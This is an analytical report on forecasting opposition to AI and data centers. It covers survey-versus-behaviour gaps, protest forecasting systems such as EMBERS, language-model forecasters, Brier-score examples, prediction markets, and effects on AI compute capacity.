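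Easier actions lose fewer people. Oegema and Klandermans (1994), in *Why Social-Movement Sympathizers Don't Participate*, followed a Dutch petition against the same missiles. Of the people who first intended to sign, 18.2 percent changed their minds over the following months, and 14.8 percent of the remainder never signed:

(1 − 0.182) × (1 − 0.148) ≈ 70 percent

Seventy percent of those who intended to sign did so, while about 40 percent of those who intended to march marched. People who failed to sign tended to be less committed and to know fewer supporters or signers.

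Van Laer (2017), in *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, used the same step-by-step approach with 2,100 potential and actual participants in a Belgian climate march, and found that personal networks and motivation matter at different stages. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, adds that people who expect a low turnout lose interest in going, which makes the turnout low. This is close to Granovetter's threshold model, except that people respond to the crowd they expect instead of the crowd they can see.

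### What people say they would do

In May 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults which actions they would "consider doing" if somebody proposed a data center in their community. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports these answers as things people *would* do, which is a much stronger claim. The table compares them with past behavior from YouGov's *Protests* (2026), a survey of 1,140 adult citizens conducted two weeks earlier.

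| Action | Would consider it against a data center | Have done it for any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 40% | 37% ever |
| Speak at, or take part in, a local meeting | 26% | 14% ever |
| Attend a protest | 20% | 10% in the past year |
| None | 38% | 46% ever (of a longer list) |

Twice as many people would consider protesting against a data center as had protested about anything in the previous year, and nearly twice as many would consider speaking at a meeting as had ever taken part in one. People who have never protested might do so over a data center proposed near their homes, so past behavior doesn't set a firm limit on turnout. Even if only a tenth of the 20 percent who would consider protesting did so, a county of 100,000 adults would have 2,000 protesters.

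The rankings are more believable than the percentages. Petitions come first in both columns, and about three times as many people would speak against a data center as for one (8.9 percent), which fits the hostile tone of public comments at council meetings. A forecaster could reasonably use the rankings to predict which tactics will be most common, even if the percentages are wrong.

The prices people name in surveys are also hard to interpret. The University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate for every resident would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent wanted more than $1 million or refused at any price. In the Politico poll, an extra $60 a year was enough to turn many supporters away. The rebate was hypothetical, and people who imagined they were negotiating had a reason to name a high figure.

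Polls show concern about AI more clearly than they show its effect on how people vote. Blue Rose Research (2026) found early in the year that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen the most. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. When neither party has a lead on an issue, a candidate can't easily win votes on it without a distinctive position.

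Polls are less useful for forecasting strikes over AI, because people can approve of striking without giving anything up or having a union. In the YouGov survey, 73 percent considered going on strike always or usually acceptable, but only 6 percent had ever done so.

In the same survey, 5 percent of respondents called threats of physical violence against political figures always or usually acceptable, and 6 percent said the same of rioting and of defacing property. The questions were about protest in general, so they don't measure sympathy for attacks over AI.

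Careless answers can also easily inflate small percentages like these. Suppose 1 percent of respondents truly approve of threats, and another 8 percent click through the survey without reading, with half of them choosing "acceptable". The poll would then show 5 percent approval, and four fifths of the apparent supporters would be careless respondents. Even real approval predicts almost nothing about attacks, because 5 percent of American adults is more than 12 million people, while the serious attacks on AI targets in 2026 involved only a handful.

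### Telling people about automation

Most surveys can't check whether people do what they say they will. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) made a rough check in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a discussion paper from the Rockwool Foundation Berlin. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 and offered them real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43 percent said they would sign one, but about 3 percent of the sample did, or one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

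The study mainly tested whether political messages about automation and AI mobilize people. The researchers randomly gave some participants a statement from a fictitious politician. One version promised growth and new jobs, another predicted worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined the two. The table gives the changes in percentage points compared with a control group that read nothing.

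| Outcome | Control group | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | – | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle says that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization, which is true of the optimistic and balanced statements but not of the pessimistic one, the closest to what opponents of AI would say. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want government action but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition. The balanced statement mostly reduced support for a petition in favor of AI, which opponents would be unlikely to mind.

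One possible reason for the null result is that the message was not new to many participants, since 66 percent of the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Participants also read the statement alone, without a friend or colleague asking them whether they were coming, and the Dutch studies suggest that such contact matters a great deal.

The statements didn't change how likely participants thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology. Battiston and colleagues write that the statements didn't increase demand for redistribution, but their estimates show small increases after all three, including the optimistic one. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

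The real signatures are also limited as evidence. The researchers couldn't match them to the statements people had read, so the effects in the table concern only what people said they would do. The link to the petition came at the end of the survey, when some participants may have just wanted to finish. Battiston and colleagues calculate that a 3 percent signing rate would mean 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but that assumes every adult sees the petition. They did the fieldwork before most of the American fights over data centers, so a repeat in 2026 might well find more people willing to sign.

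A more personal warning may have more effect. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The video affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Battiston and colleagues also cite a study by Borwein and colleagues in which voters rewarded candidates less for protecting workers from automation than for protecting them from offshoring. Neither result concerns protests or strikes. A direct test would be to show workers such a video, invite half of them to a real union meeting, and count who comes.

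### Reddit as a cheap survey

Surveys cost money and take weeks, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers and their 102,328 comments, and used an open-source language model to label each post as for, against or neutral. Posts against data centers outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments. The gap widened over 86 weeks. Of the arguments against data centers, 43 percent were about the use of resources such as water and power, and 34 percent were about secrecy and disputes over where to build.

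By coincidence, Gallup's result of 71 percent against and 27 percent in favor is also 2.6 to 1. The match doesn't prove that Reddit posts measure public opinion accurately, because the posts span more than a decade, including years when survey results were much more favorable to data centers, and the people who write them aren't a sample of any population. Koyama and colleagues found that the number of posts rose along with Google searches for "data center". That suggests Reddit posting follows public attention, but not necessarily opposition, since people also search for things they like.

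The labels also have problems. Two people who labeled the same posts had an agreement score of 0.786, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best model reached 83 percent of that level, or about 0.65. A more serious problem is that the model was instructed to label news of a rejected data center as "against", even if the person who posted it had no view. Measured opposition on Reddit therefore rises automatically when councils reject more projects. A forecaster who combined the Reddit series with a count of rejections would count some of the same events twice.

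Language models can also replace the respondents. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) used AI agents in place of local residents and found net support for data centers of about 41 points in Taylor County, Texas, and −5 in Loudoun County, Virginia. Real county polls are rare, which makes such figures appealing but often leaves nothing to check them against. National opinion also swung from roughly even to strongly negative within a year, and an agent that relies on older text could easily miss such a change.

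### What opinion adds to event records

Polls are most useful for forecasting ballot results. Voting is private and takes little effort, and the state invites every registered voter, so most of the steps at which the Dutch sympathizers dropped out matter less. Excluding respondents who took no side turns a poll into a rough vote forecast. For local data centers, that gives 72 percent against in Gallup's poll (71 / 98) and 81 percent in Annenberg's (61 / 75). A June 2026 poll in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) had 49 percent for a moratorium on new data centers and 16 percent against, which gives 75 percent in favor. In the November ballots that Miklian collected, the restrictive side's median share was 77 percent, within the range of the three polls. The towns that voted weren't typical, so the match may be partly luck.

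Polls help much less in predicting which county will organize. Opposition in Gallup's survey ranged only from 63 percent in the West to 76 percent in the Midwest, with no meaningful difference by income, education or urban and rural residence. Opposition this widespread can't explain why only about 13 percent of counties restrict data centers soon after an announcement. National samples are also too small to find local exceptions, since a poll of 1,000 people averages one respondent for every three counties.

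Officials might learn little from a local poll that they don't already believe. In a survey of Michigan's local governments, 74 percent of officials said that most of their residents would oppose a large data center in or near the community, according to CLOSUP's *Residents support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*. For a forecast of a council vote, members' beliefs about their voters may matter more than the voters' actual opinions. Forecasters can look for those beliefs in minutes and interviews.

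It's also unclear whether opinion changes before protest or after it. ACLED's count of data center demonstrations doubled in April 2026, between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys. Growing hostility may have produced the protests, or news of the protests may have made people more hostile. Monthly polls could distinguish these explanations better than two surveys four months apart.

The most valuable new survey for a forecaster would ask residents of counties where a developer has just announced a data center whether they oppose it, whether anybody has invited them to a meeting, and whether they know someone who is going. Researchers would call the same people after the vote to find out who went. With a few hundred opponents in each of several counties, they could estimate the share who drop out at each step. Forecasters now have to take that estimate from data on a Dutch march against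 missiles.

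## Forecasting models and how well they do

A forecast about opposition to AI can be checked if it has a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding what happened. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, had a question about whether at least 10,000 people would attend a protest against AI in a Western country by the end of 2025 (*Large anti-AI protest in a Western country by EOY2025?*). Shortly before the question closed, the probability of a "yes" was 11 percent, and Manifold later resolved it as "no".

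The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Manifold forecast scores (0.11 − 0)², or 0.012. If 10,000 people had marched on the last day, it would have scored (0.11 − 1)², or 0.79. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

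A low score may just mean that the question was easy. PauseAI's London protest in June 2025 drew about 60 people, so it took little skill to doubt that 10,000 would march by December. Judging skill requires comparing a forecast with a simple rule, such as assuming that next month will resemble this month.

### Forty alerts a day

EMBERS, a system funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, began forecasting civil unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. It sent about 40 alerts a day (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*). Each alert gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason and a probability.

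The alerts came from five models. One searched news, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases such as "plan to strike" near a future date. Another combined counts of protest-related words with exchange rates and other data. A third learned new keywords from Twitter, which let EMBERS detect Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper. The fourth tracked how posts spread between users, and the fifth repeated common patterns from the past three months. Software then merged the results and removed duplicates.

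Analysts at MITRE, an independent organization, compiled the real protests from newspapers. Each match between an alert and a protest could earn up to one point for the date, place, type of event and group. The date score fell by a seventh of a point for each day of error:

Date score = 1 − min(days off, 7) / 7

In one month, 69 percent of alerts matched a protest, 82 percent of protests had an alert, and the average match scored 3.11 out of 4. An alert that was two days off but otherwise perfect scored 3.71. After three years, the average score was 3.4 and 87 percent of alerts matched a protest, according to *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016).

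These figures are less impressive than they look. Under the looser matching rule, an alert could match any protest in the same country within a week of the predicted date, and the ten countries had hundreds of protests a month. EMBERS also counted its average lead of nearly nine days up to the day a newspaper reported the protest, so an alert sent after the protest had begun could still count as a forecast.

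A more informative test by Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a simple rule that assumed protests would continue at their rate over the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher under loose matching, and 1.0 point higher when the predicted city had to be within 300 kilometers of the real one. Its advantage was large in months of upheaval, such as June 2013 in Brazil, but the simple rule did about as well in an ordinary month like November 2013.

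The probabilities in the alerts were less useful. EMBERS had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.24 in the month when 69 percent of its alerts matched. Giving every alert a probability of 69 percent would have scored 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.21. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, and alerts with higher probabilities did come true more often. But the probabilities needed correction, and by the third year EMBERS was still only about as accurate as this kind of constant forecast (0.12 against 0.11).

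### Forecasts of violence

ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) doesn't forecast protests, but it uses recent ones as one of its inputs. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes weekly predictions of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians for every country and province, covering the next six four-week periods. CAST can't estimate the number of demonstrations against data centers, but a similar model could be trained on ACLED's protest records.

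CAST predicted 16,227 violent events worldwide for December 2024, but 13,550 occurred, according to ACLED (2025). The difference of 2,677 is 16 percent of the forecast and 20 percent of the actual total. In eight of the countries with at least 20 events, the number of events was within 5 percent of the forecast. Worldwide totals can look accurate when errors in different countries cancel out.

ACLED displays a moving average of past events beside each forecast, so users can compare CAST with a simple rule. CAST's worldwide forecast for January 2025 was 13,971 events, 3 percent above December's actual count, so assuming that January would resemble December would have given almost the same total. CAST could be useful in the provinces where its forecasts differ from that assumption.

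### What language models add

*From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) forecasts roadblocks in Bolivia, where protesters blocked at least one of six major highways on about 40 percent of days in the study period. This gives a model plenty of past cases to learn from. The paper uses small language models to turn the meaning of news headlines into numbers and combines these with a model of weekly and yearly patterns. Over 1,762 test days, adding the news improved the Brier score of next-day forecasts from 0.247 to 0.220.

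Forecasting the long-run average of 40 percent every day would have given a Brier score of about 0.24. The seasonal model did slightly worse than that, and the combined model did only about 8 percent better. News alone was about as good as guessing. SARIMA, a standard statistical model that used only past roadblocks, scored 0.223 a day ahead and was better at separating blocked days from open ones. Its probabilities became less reliable further ahead, and from about the third day on, models that combined news with seasonal patterns had clearly better Brier scores.

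General-purpose chatbots did badly in a test of whether deaths in a conflict would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, on 660 cases in 22 countries. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from countries with little English-language news coverage, while GPT-4o never predicted one in the 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries. A simple regression that didn't use the country as an input beat both. Giving the chatbots recent event counts made their overall results worse.

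Newer systems are much more accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench, the institute's test, includes questions based on ACLED data. One system also ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-platform questions, which often require judgment about unusual events. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it extrapolated their scores to the new questions.

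In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objected that some early AI results faded as more questions resolved and that AI's errors on market questions were about 50 percent larger. The July results made the second objection largely out of date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes a limitation that still matters for forecasting protest. ACLED questions follow fixed templates, such as whether a country will have more events of a certain type in the next 30 days than its monthly average over the past year. A good score on them mainly shows that a system can extend a series of counts, and is weaker evidence that it can predict which county will have its first protest.

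Forecasters don't have to choose between a language model and a simple rule. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, compared four models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was 25 percent worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two improved the existing score by 3.35 percent. In its simplest form, the combination is

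Combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

where g is the existing forecast, f is the language model's forecast and λ is the weight on their disagreement. Suppose past records give a county a 15 percent chance of restricting data centers, and a language model that has read the council minutes estimates 40 percent. With a weight of 0.2, the combined forecast is 15 + 0.2 × 25, or 20 percent. Forecasters estimate the weight from earlier questions by checking whether the existing forecast tended to be wrong in the direction of the model's disagreement. The model should also make its estimate before seeing the existing forecast, because showing it that forecast cut the benefit of combining them by about half.

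### Why the first protest is the hardest to predict

Suppose 10 of 100 counties have a protest this month. Next month, 6 of those 10 have another, and 4 of the other 90 have their first. A forecaster who assumes that nothing will change is right about 92 counties but misses all four new protests. A forecast can therefore have a high overall score without predicting any of the places where opposition starts.

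Continuing protests are easier to predict than new ones because organizers already have contact lists, reporters are paying attention, and the grievance is known. Before the first protest, a model has to rely on weaker signs, most of which also appear in places where no protest follows. EMBERS missed the start of Brazil's large protests in June 2013, which followed a bus fare increase from 3.00 to 3.20 reais, but it forecast their later growth. About 68 percent of its alerts in that period came from the model that looked for announcements of planned protests.

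Muthiah and colleagues sort protests by whether their cause and timing are known in advance. The coordinated data center protests of July 18, 2026 had a known cause and date, so a system like EMBERS could have found the announcement. A sudden protest over brown tap water near a data center would have a familiar cause but no predictable date. Forecasters may know about hundreds of similar grievances but not which ones will lead to protests.

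Forecasting systems can make mistakes even about protests that are announced in advance. Mexican protesters referred to December 1, 2014 as "#1Dmx", which EMBERS didn't recognize as a date. It forecast a nationwide event that day but missed the cities and the size. Three months later it underestimated protests in Brazil, partly because its engineers had simply translated its Spanish rules for reading dates into Portuguese.

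### A forecast for one county

A county's first restriction on data centers is always a new event, so assuming that next month will resemble this month gives a forecast of "no" every time. Miklian's county records, which run from January 2017 to October 2026, make a better forecast possible. Suppose a developer has just announced the county's first data center. The background rate comes from all the months in which Miklian observed a county that had not yet acted:

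325 first restrictions / 326,374 county-months ≈ 0.10 percent a month

In the announcement month and the five months after it, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher. Adding the two gives 1.86 percent a month, and over six months

1 − (1 − 0.0186)⁶ ≈ 10.7 percent

Of the 274 counties with a dated announcement, 33 (12 percent) adopted their first restriction in that period. The 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 16 percent, so the forecast fits. This isn't an independent test, because the increase of 1.76 points was estimated from the same counties.

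Giving each of the 274 counties a 10.7 percent chance produces a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.120 for always forecasting "no". The improvement is modest because every county gets the same probability. A better model that correctly gave half the counties a 20 percent chance and the other half 4 percent would have an expected score of 0.099. Residents and developers would find that model far more useful even though its score is only slightly lower, so small differences in the Brier score can matter a great deal when events are rare.

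The forecast of 10.7 percent is too low for an announcement made now. Of the 603 restrictions on record, 534 date from 2026, but the background rate averages that year with nine earlier years in which restrictions were rare. Miklian's 1.76 points measure the difference between counties in the same calendar month, so they should be added to the current background rate. For counties without a project, that rate was about 0.9 percent a month in 2026. The total is then 2.66 percent a month, and

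1 − (1 − 0.0266)⁶ ≈ 15 percent

The effect of an announcement may also have grown. If it has doubled to 3.52 points, the six-month chance is about 24 percent. But many of the counties most willing to restrict data centers have already done so, which should lower the rate among those that remain. For a county that learns of its first project in December 2026, 15 to 20 percent seems a reasonable estimate if nothing else is known. The estimate should be much lower if state law forbids local restrictions, and higher if the council has already scheduled a vote on one.

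### Public predictions about opposition to AI

Most public predictions about opposition to AI either have not resolved yet or are too vague to score. The table gives the status of several of them as of December 2026.

| Prediction | Probability | Deadline | Result or possible Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people protest against AI in a Western country | 11% | End of 2025 | No: 0.012 |
| A flashpoint brings out millions worldwide | about 33% | July 2027 | 0.11 if no, 0.45 if yes |
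| More than 500,000 people demonstrate against automation or AI | 71% | 2028 | 0.50 if no, 0.08 if yes |
| 100,000 people protest against AI | 74% | Before 2030 | 0.55 if no, 0.07 if yes |
| Data center protests increase before the US midterms | "likely" | November 2026 | Probably right, but no score |
| Opposition to data centers has shifted structurally | None | None | Unsettled, no score |

In July 2025, an observer who had started a log of AI protests gave a tentative 33 percent chance that such protests would involve millions of people within two years. The observer thought the most likely causes were large-scale job losses or a mishandled government surveillance program. The August 2026 protests against Flock's cameras fit the second cause, but organizers reported only about 25,000 registrations.

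If the chance of a flashpoint had been the same every month, it would have fallen as time passed without one. With 7 of the 24 months left, it would now be

1 − 0.67^(7/24) ≈ 11 percent

One could argue for a higher figure because opposition grew during 2026, or a lower one because no protest has come close to a million people. The wording is also ambiguous: the observer wrote of people who "lend their voice" to protests, so a petition with millions of signatures might count.

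ACLED forecast that demonstrations over data centers would "likely increase" before the November midterms. This looks right, since there were 142 protests in July alone and ACLED had counted only about 75 from January to April. But "likely" could mean 60 percent or 90 percent, and ACLED didn't define the starting level or the months to compare. If it meant the last weeks of the campaign, the July protests wouldn't show whether the forecast was correct.

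After 75 projects were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch called this a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike. The drop to 45 in the second quarter doesn't refute that claim, because 45 is still nearly four times the 2025 average of 12 per quarter. Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports, so it has a commercial reason to find the trend important. It could have made the prediction testable by saying, for example, that each of the next four quarters would have at least 30 blocked or delayed projects.

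Prediction markets give exact probabilities but often have few participants and unclear rules. The question about 500,000 demonstrators, Manifold's *Major protest against automation/AI dev. by 2028?*, has 23 traders. It would also count a smaller crowd in a small country if the crowd were large for the population. Manifold's *We will see a 100k person anti-AI protest before 2030* has 191 traders and gives a probability of 74 percent. An earlier copy of the page showed 187 traders and 48 percent, so the forecast rose by 26 points with only four more traders.

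Traders on the 100,000-person question have asked whether protests in several cities would count together, whose crowd estimate would decide the result, and whether AI would have to be the main issue. These details could change the result. For example, a coordinated day of protests with 200 people in each of 500 towns would reach the total only if the towns were counted together.

The wording problem is worse in *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, a question from the betting market Polymarket. Its rules require a bill that suspends approvals for new AI data centers "anywhere in the United States" to become law by the end of 2026, and a pause on all data centers also qualifies. If city ordinances count, the question was settled long ago, because local governments have adopted hundreds of them, but they are irrelevant if only state or federal laws count. The market's price would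 therefore combine traders' views about politics with their guesses about how Polymarket would interpret the word "bill".

### What limits accuracy

Changes in how people collect records can look like changes in opposition. A model trained on Moratorium Nation's data, for example, could learn that councils act most often from May to July, partly because its researchers searched systematically in those months of 2026. Forecasters should test a model on a period with steady record-keeping, or at least include the search dates in the model.

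There are also too few past cases to tell good forecasters from mediocre ones quickly. Suppose one forecaster gives every county a 12 percent chance of a restriction, another gives 20 percent, and the true rate is 12 percent. The first will have a lower Brier score by 0.0064 on average, but luck changes the difference by about 0.052 from county to county. They would need about 260 independent counties before the better forecaster's lead was likely to exceed twice its margin of chance:

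(2 × 0.052 / 0.0064)² ≈ 260

That is nearly as many as the 274 counties in Miklian's study. Protests by hundreds of thousands of people and attacks on AI executives are so rare that forecasters may never have enough cases for such a test.

A single event can also make a sensible forecast look bad. A forecast that gives only an average will be too high in most months and far too low in a month with a coordinated day of action, such as July 2026. A range represents this variation better.

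Forecasts become harder to score when companies and governments respond to them. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 counties a 40 percent chance of restricting a proposed data center if the developer proceeds. Developers read the forecast and withdraw from 50 of the counties, so those councils have no reason to act. About 20 counties adopt restrictions instead of 40, and the model appears to have predicted twice the true risk. To avoid this, a forecaster can state the probability as conditional on the developer proceeding, and score only the counties where that happens.

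Publishing a forecast can also make a protest more likely. Klandermans found that people lose interest in going when they expect a low turnout, so a forecast of a large crowd may persuade some people to come. Organizers then have a reason to promote high forecasts, accurate or not.

### Who benefits from protest forecasts

Forecasts can help authorities suppress the protests they predict. One EMBERS alert warned of a violent protest in Caracas on February 18, 2014. Its automatically generated summary listed the opposition leader Leopoldo López as one of the main people involved. López surrendered to the authorities that day and spent years in prison and under house arrest. There is no sign that Venezuela's government used EMBERS, and it already knew who López was. But a similar system could help a government find lesser-known organizers and detain them before a march.

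Muthiah and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the technology, but argue that it can also help them respond to complaints early. Protesting takes far more time and effort than answering a poll, so it better shows how much people care about an issue. If officials act on a grievance in time, fewer people may need to protest, and the city avoids some disruption and police costs. Muthiah and colleagues also suggest that better information about public feeling could encourage some dictatorships to negotiate a transition to democracy.

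The case for early response is convincing for a county board. If it expects strong opposition to a data center, it can hold a hearing before negotiating tax breaks, or require the developer to disclose water and electricity use. Rucht's finding that early negotiation helped governments avoid the worst escalation over nuclear power supports this. The argument about dictatorships is much weaker, because a ruler who learns which group will march in which city can arrest its leaders as easily as negotiate with them. Muthiah and colleagues' main safeguard is transparent and accountable democratic government, which people in dictatorships don't have.

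Officials who act on forecasts may also make the data behind them less reliable. If a council makes concessions whenever software predicts a protest, groups can win concessions by posting calls for protests they don't intend to hold. The council would then learn less from those posts about which issues people are willing to protest over.

Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti designed their model to help transport firms avoid roadblocks, and write that nobody should use it to criminalize protest. A developer could use a county model to look for sites where residents are slow to hear about projects. This strategy might not work, because in Miklian's data, counties with news coverage of the project adopted restrictions about as often as counties without it. It could still do harm, because residents with little local news would have even less time to question a project before officials approve it.

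Residents and campaign groups could use the same model to decide where to send a lawyer or an organizer, but only if they have access to it. Data Center Watch publishes a summary of its findings and sells the project-level data, which a large developer can afford more easily than a neighborhood group. Publishing county forecasts openly would reduce the developer's advantage.

A planner deciding when to schedule a hearing needs to know whether a county has a high chance of opposition in the next six months, but doesn't need the names of the organizers or the street where they will meet. Those details would mostly help someone who wanted to stop them. Forecasters can therefore publish probabilities by county and month and leave out information about individuals, with little loss to the people trying to respond early.

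## Effects on the pace and governance of AI

A county planner mainly needs to know whether residents will block a data center, but estimating the effect on the pace of AI also requires knowing what happens to the computing capacity planned for the site. The developer might never have finished the project even without opposition, or might build it in another state. Even if the capacity is lost, the AI company can still train its next model on time by reassigning machines from other uses.

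### How much capacity opponents stop

A first check suggests that opposition has had a small effect on data center development. Data Center Watch counted 75 projects as blocked or delayed over three months in early 2026, or 2.7 percent of the 2,788 in development. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* takes that total from the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group. The 2.7 percent figure may understate the effect, because the 2,788 plans built up over years. Adding the 45 projects from the next quarter raises the share to 4.3 percent.

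Reason also argues that developers cancel more projects because they propose more. That probably explains part of the increase, but it can't explain why a contested project now seems more likely to fail. Heatmap's figures for 2025 imply that developers canceled about a quarter of contested projects. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the share for 2026 at about half.

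Project counts can also mislead because data centers vary widely in size. The 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, according to Gizmodo. Project Stratos, a campus in Utah, might use 9 GW, according to Brookings. The county approved it in May 2026 over the objections of hundreds of residents. One campus of that size could add more capacity than opponents would prevent by stopping 25 smaller projects.

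The losses look larger when measured in money. Heatmap News counts at least $260 billion in canceled investment in the first nine months of 2026. Half of that fell in the third quarter, about twice Relae's estimate for the same months. The total isn't directly comparable to the more than $800 billion that technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI this year, because developers would have spread the $260 billion over several years. The true loss could also be higher, since only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

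Dividing the money by the cost of a gigawatt gives a rough capacity. Project Jarvis in Florida was to cost up to $13.5 billion for one gigawatt. If announced values include the chips, around $50 billion is more realistic:

260 / 13.5 ≈ 19 GW

260 / 50 ≈ 5 GW

The share of data center capacity that opponents have stopped depends on the total used for comparison. Figures from the market intelligence company Cleanview, reported in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026), imply about 387 GW of planned US capacity, of which opponents would have stopped 1 to 5 percent. But much of this capacity will never be built. The same losses equal 9 to 34 percent of the 56.7 GW under construction, though that range is too high because many of the canceled projects would have failed anyway.

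### Would the data center have opened on time?

Opposition is only one cause of data center delays. Developers planned to finish 140 projects with 16 GW of demand in 2026, but the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of them to slip, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction in February, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline also blamed power constraints and shortages of grid equipment.

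If a developer seeks approval and power at the same time, a dispute delays the opening only when approval takes longer than power:

Opening date = later of (approval, power) + construction time

If power takes 30 months and approval takes 12, a dispute that adds a year to the approval does not delay the opening, because approval still comes before power, at 24 months. If approval would have taken 24 months, the same dispute extends it to 36 and delays the opening by six months.

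Approval seems to have become a more common bottleneck for data centers. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* quotes the real estate firm CBRE calling community engagement a constraint "on par with power procurement". Yet CBRE also found a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, 25 percent more than a year earlier. Opposition may have reduced that figure, but it clearly hasn't outweighed demand.

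Some data center construction has moved to new regions. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the largest construction market, and developers are heading for rural Georgia, partly because they expect easier approval there. CBRE also points to West Texas, Indiana and the Canadian province of Alberta, where Meta plans a $13 billion development. Miklian did not find a clear effect of early restrictions on construction. Both the moves and Miklian's result support the view that opposition only relocates data centers. But cheap land, power and tax breaks also drew developers to these places, so opposition doesn't explain the whole shift.

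Moving is also getting harder. Georgia and Texas have just elected governors who want a pause. A company that loses a site can't easily rent space either, because only 1.4 percent of capacity in CBRE's main markets is vacant and tenants have leased 80 percent of what is under construction.

### From lost gigawatts to lost time

A rough estimate of the computing lost in a year multiplies three numbers:

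Lost capacity = capacity canceled × share that would have been built × share not replaced elsewhere

The table takes the canceled capacity from the range above and uses invented values for the two shares. To turn the loss into time, it assumes that available computing doubles every year. Losing a fraction x then delays any given level of computing by

12 × log₂(1 / (1 − x)) months

where x is the lost capacity divided by the 56.7 GW under construction.

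| Case | Canceled | Would have been built | Not replaced | Lost | x | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 GW | 30% | 20% | 0.3 GW | 0.5% | 3 days |
| Middle | 10 GW | 50% | 40% | 2 GW | 3.5% | 19 days |
| High | 19 GW | 70% | 70% | 9.3 GW | 16% | 3 months |

The delay to the most advanced models is probably shorter than the table suggests. A company short of computing power can give its next training run priority and raise prices for chatbot users or limit their use. A site that opens a year late can also install newer chips, which do more work with the same electricity. The delay would be longer than estimated if opponents blocked the one campus that a company had reserved for its largest training run, because splitting the run among smaller sites takes extra engineering.

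### Statewide pauses

A statewide pause could stop far more data center capacity than a county one. Legislators filed over 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. By July, lawmakers in 14 states other than New York had considered bills to ban or delay construction. Six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another, S&P Global reports. Maine Governor Janet Mills issued the veto in late April, blocking what would have been the first statewide moratorium, according to ACLED.

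New York became the first state with a pause on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted new data center projects that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) says projects with over 12 gigawatts of demand, not all of them data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state. Long and Webb's *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026) says the industry feared that other Democrats would copy Hochul. The next large state to act was Texas, where Republican Governor Greg Abbott, who had once courted the industry, began a pause on new grid approvals and state permits in August.

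Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms and took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Of the 34 winning candidates for governor covered in Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), 12 support a ban or moratorium. The table, which draws mainly on Thomas and Data Center Watch, shows where several states stood in early December.

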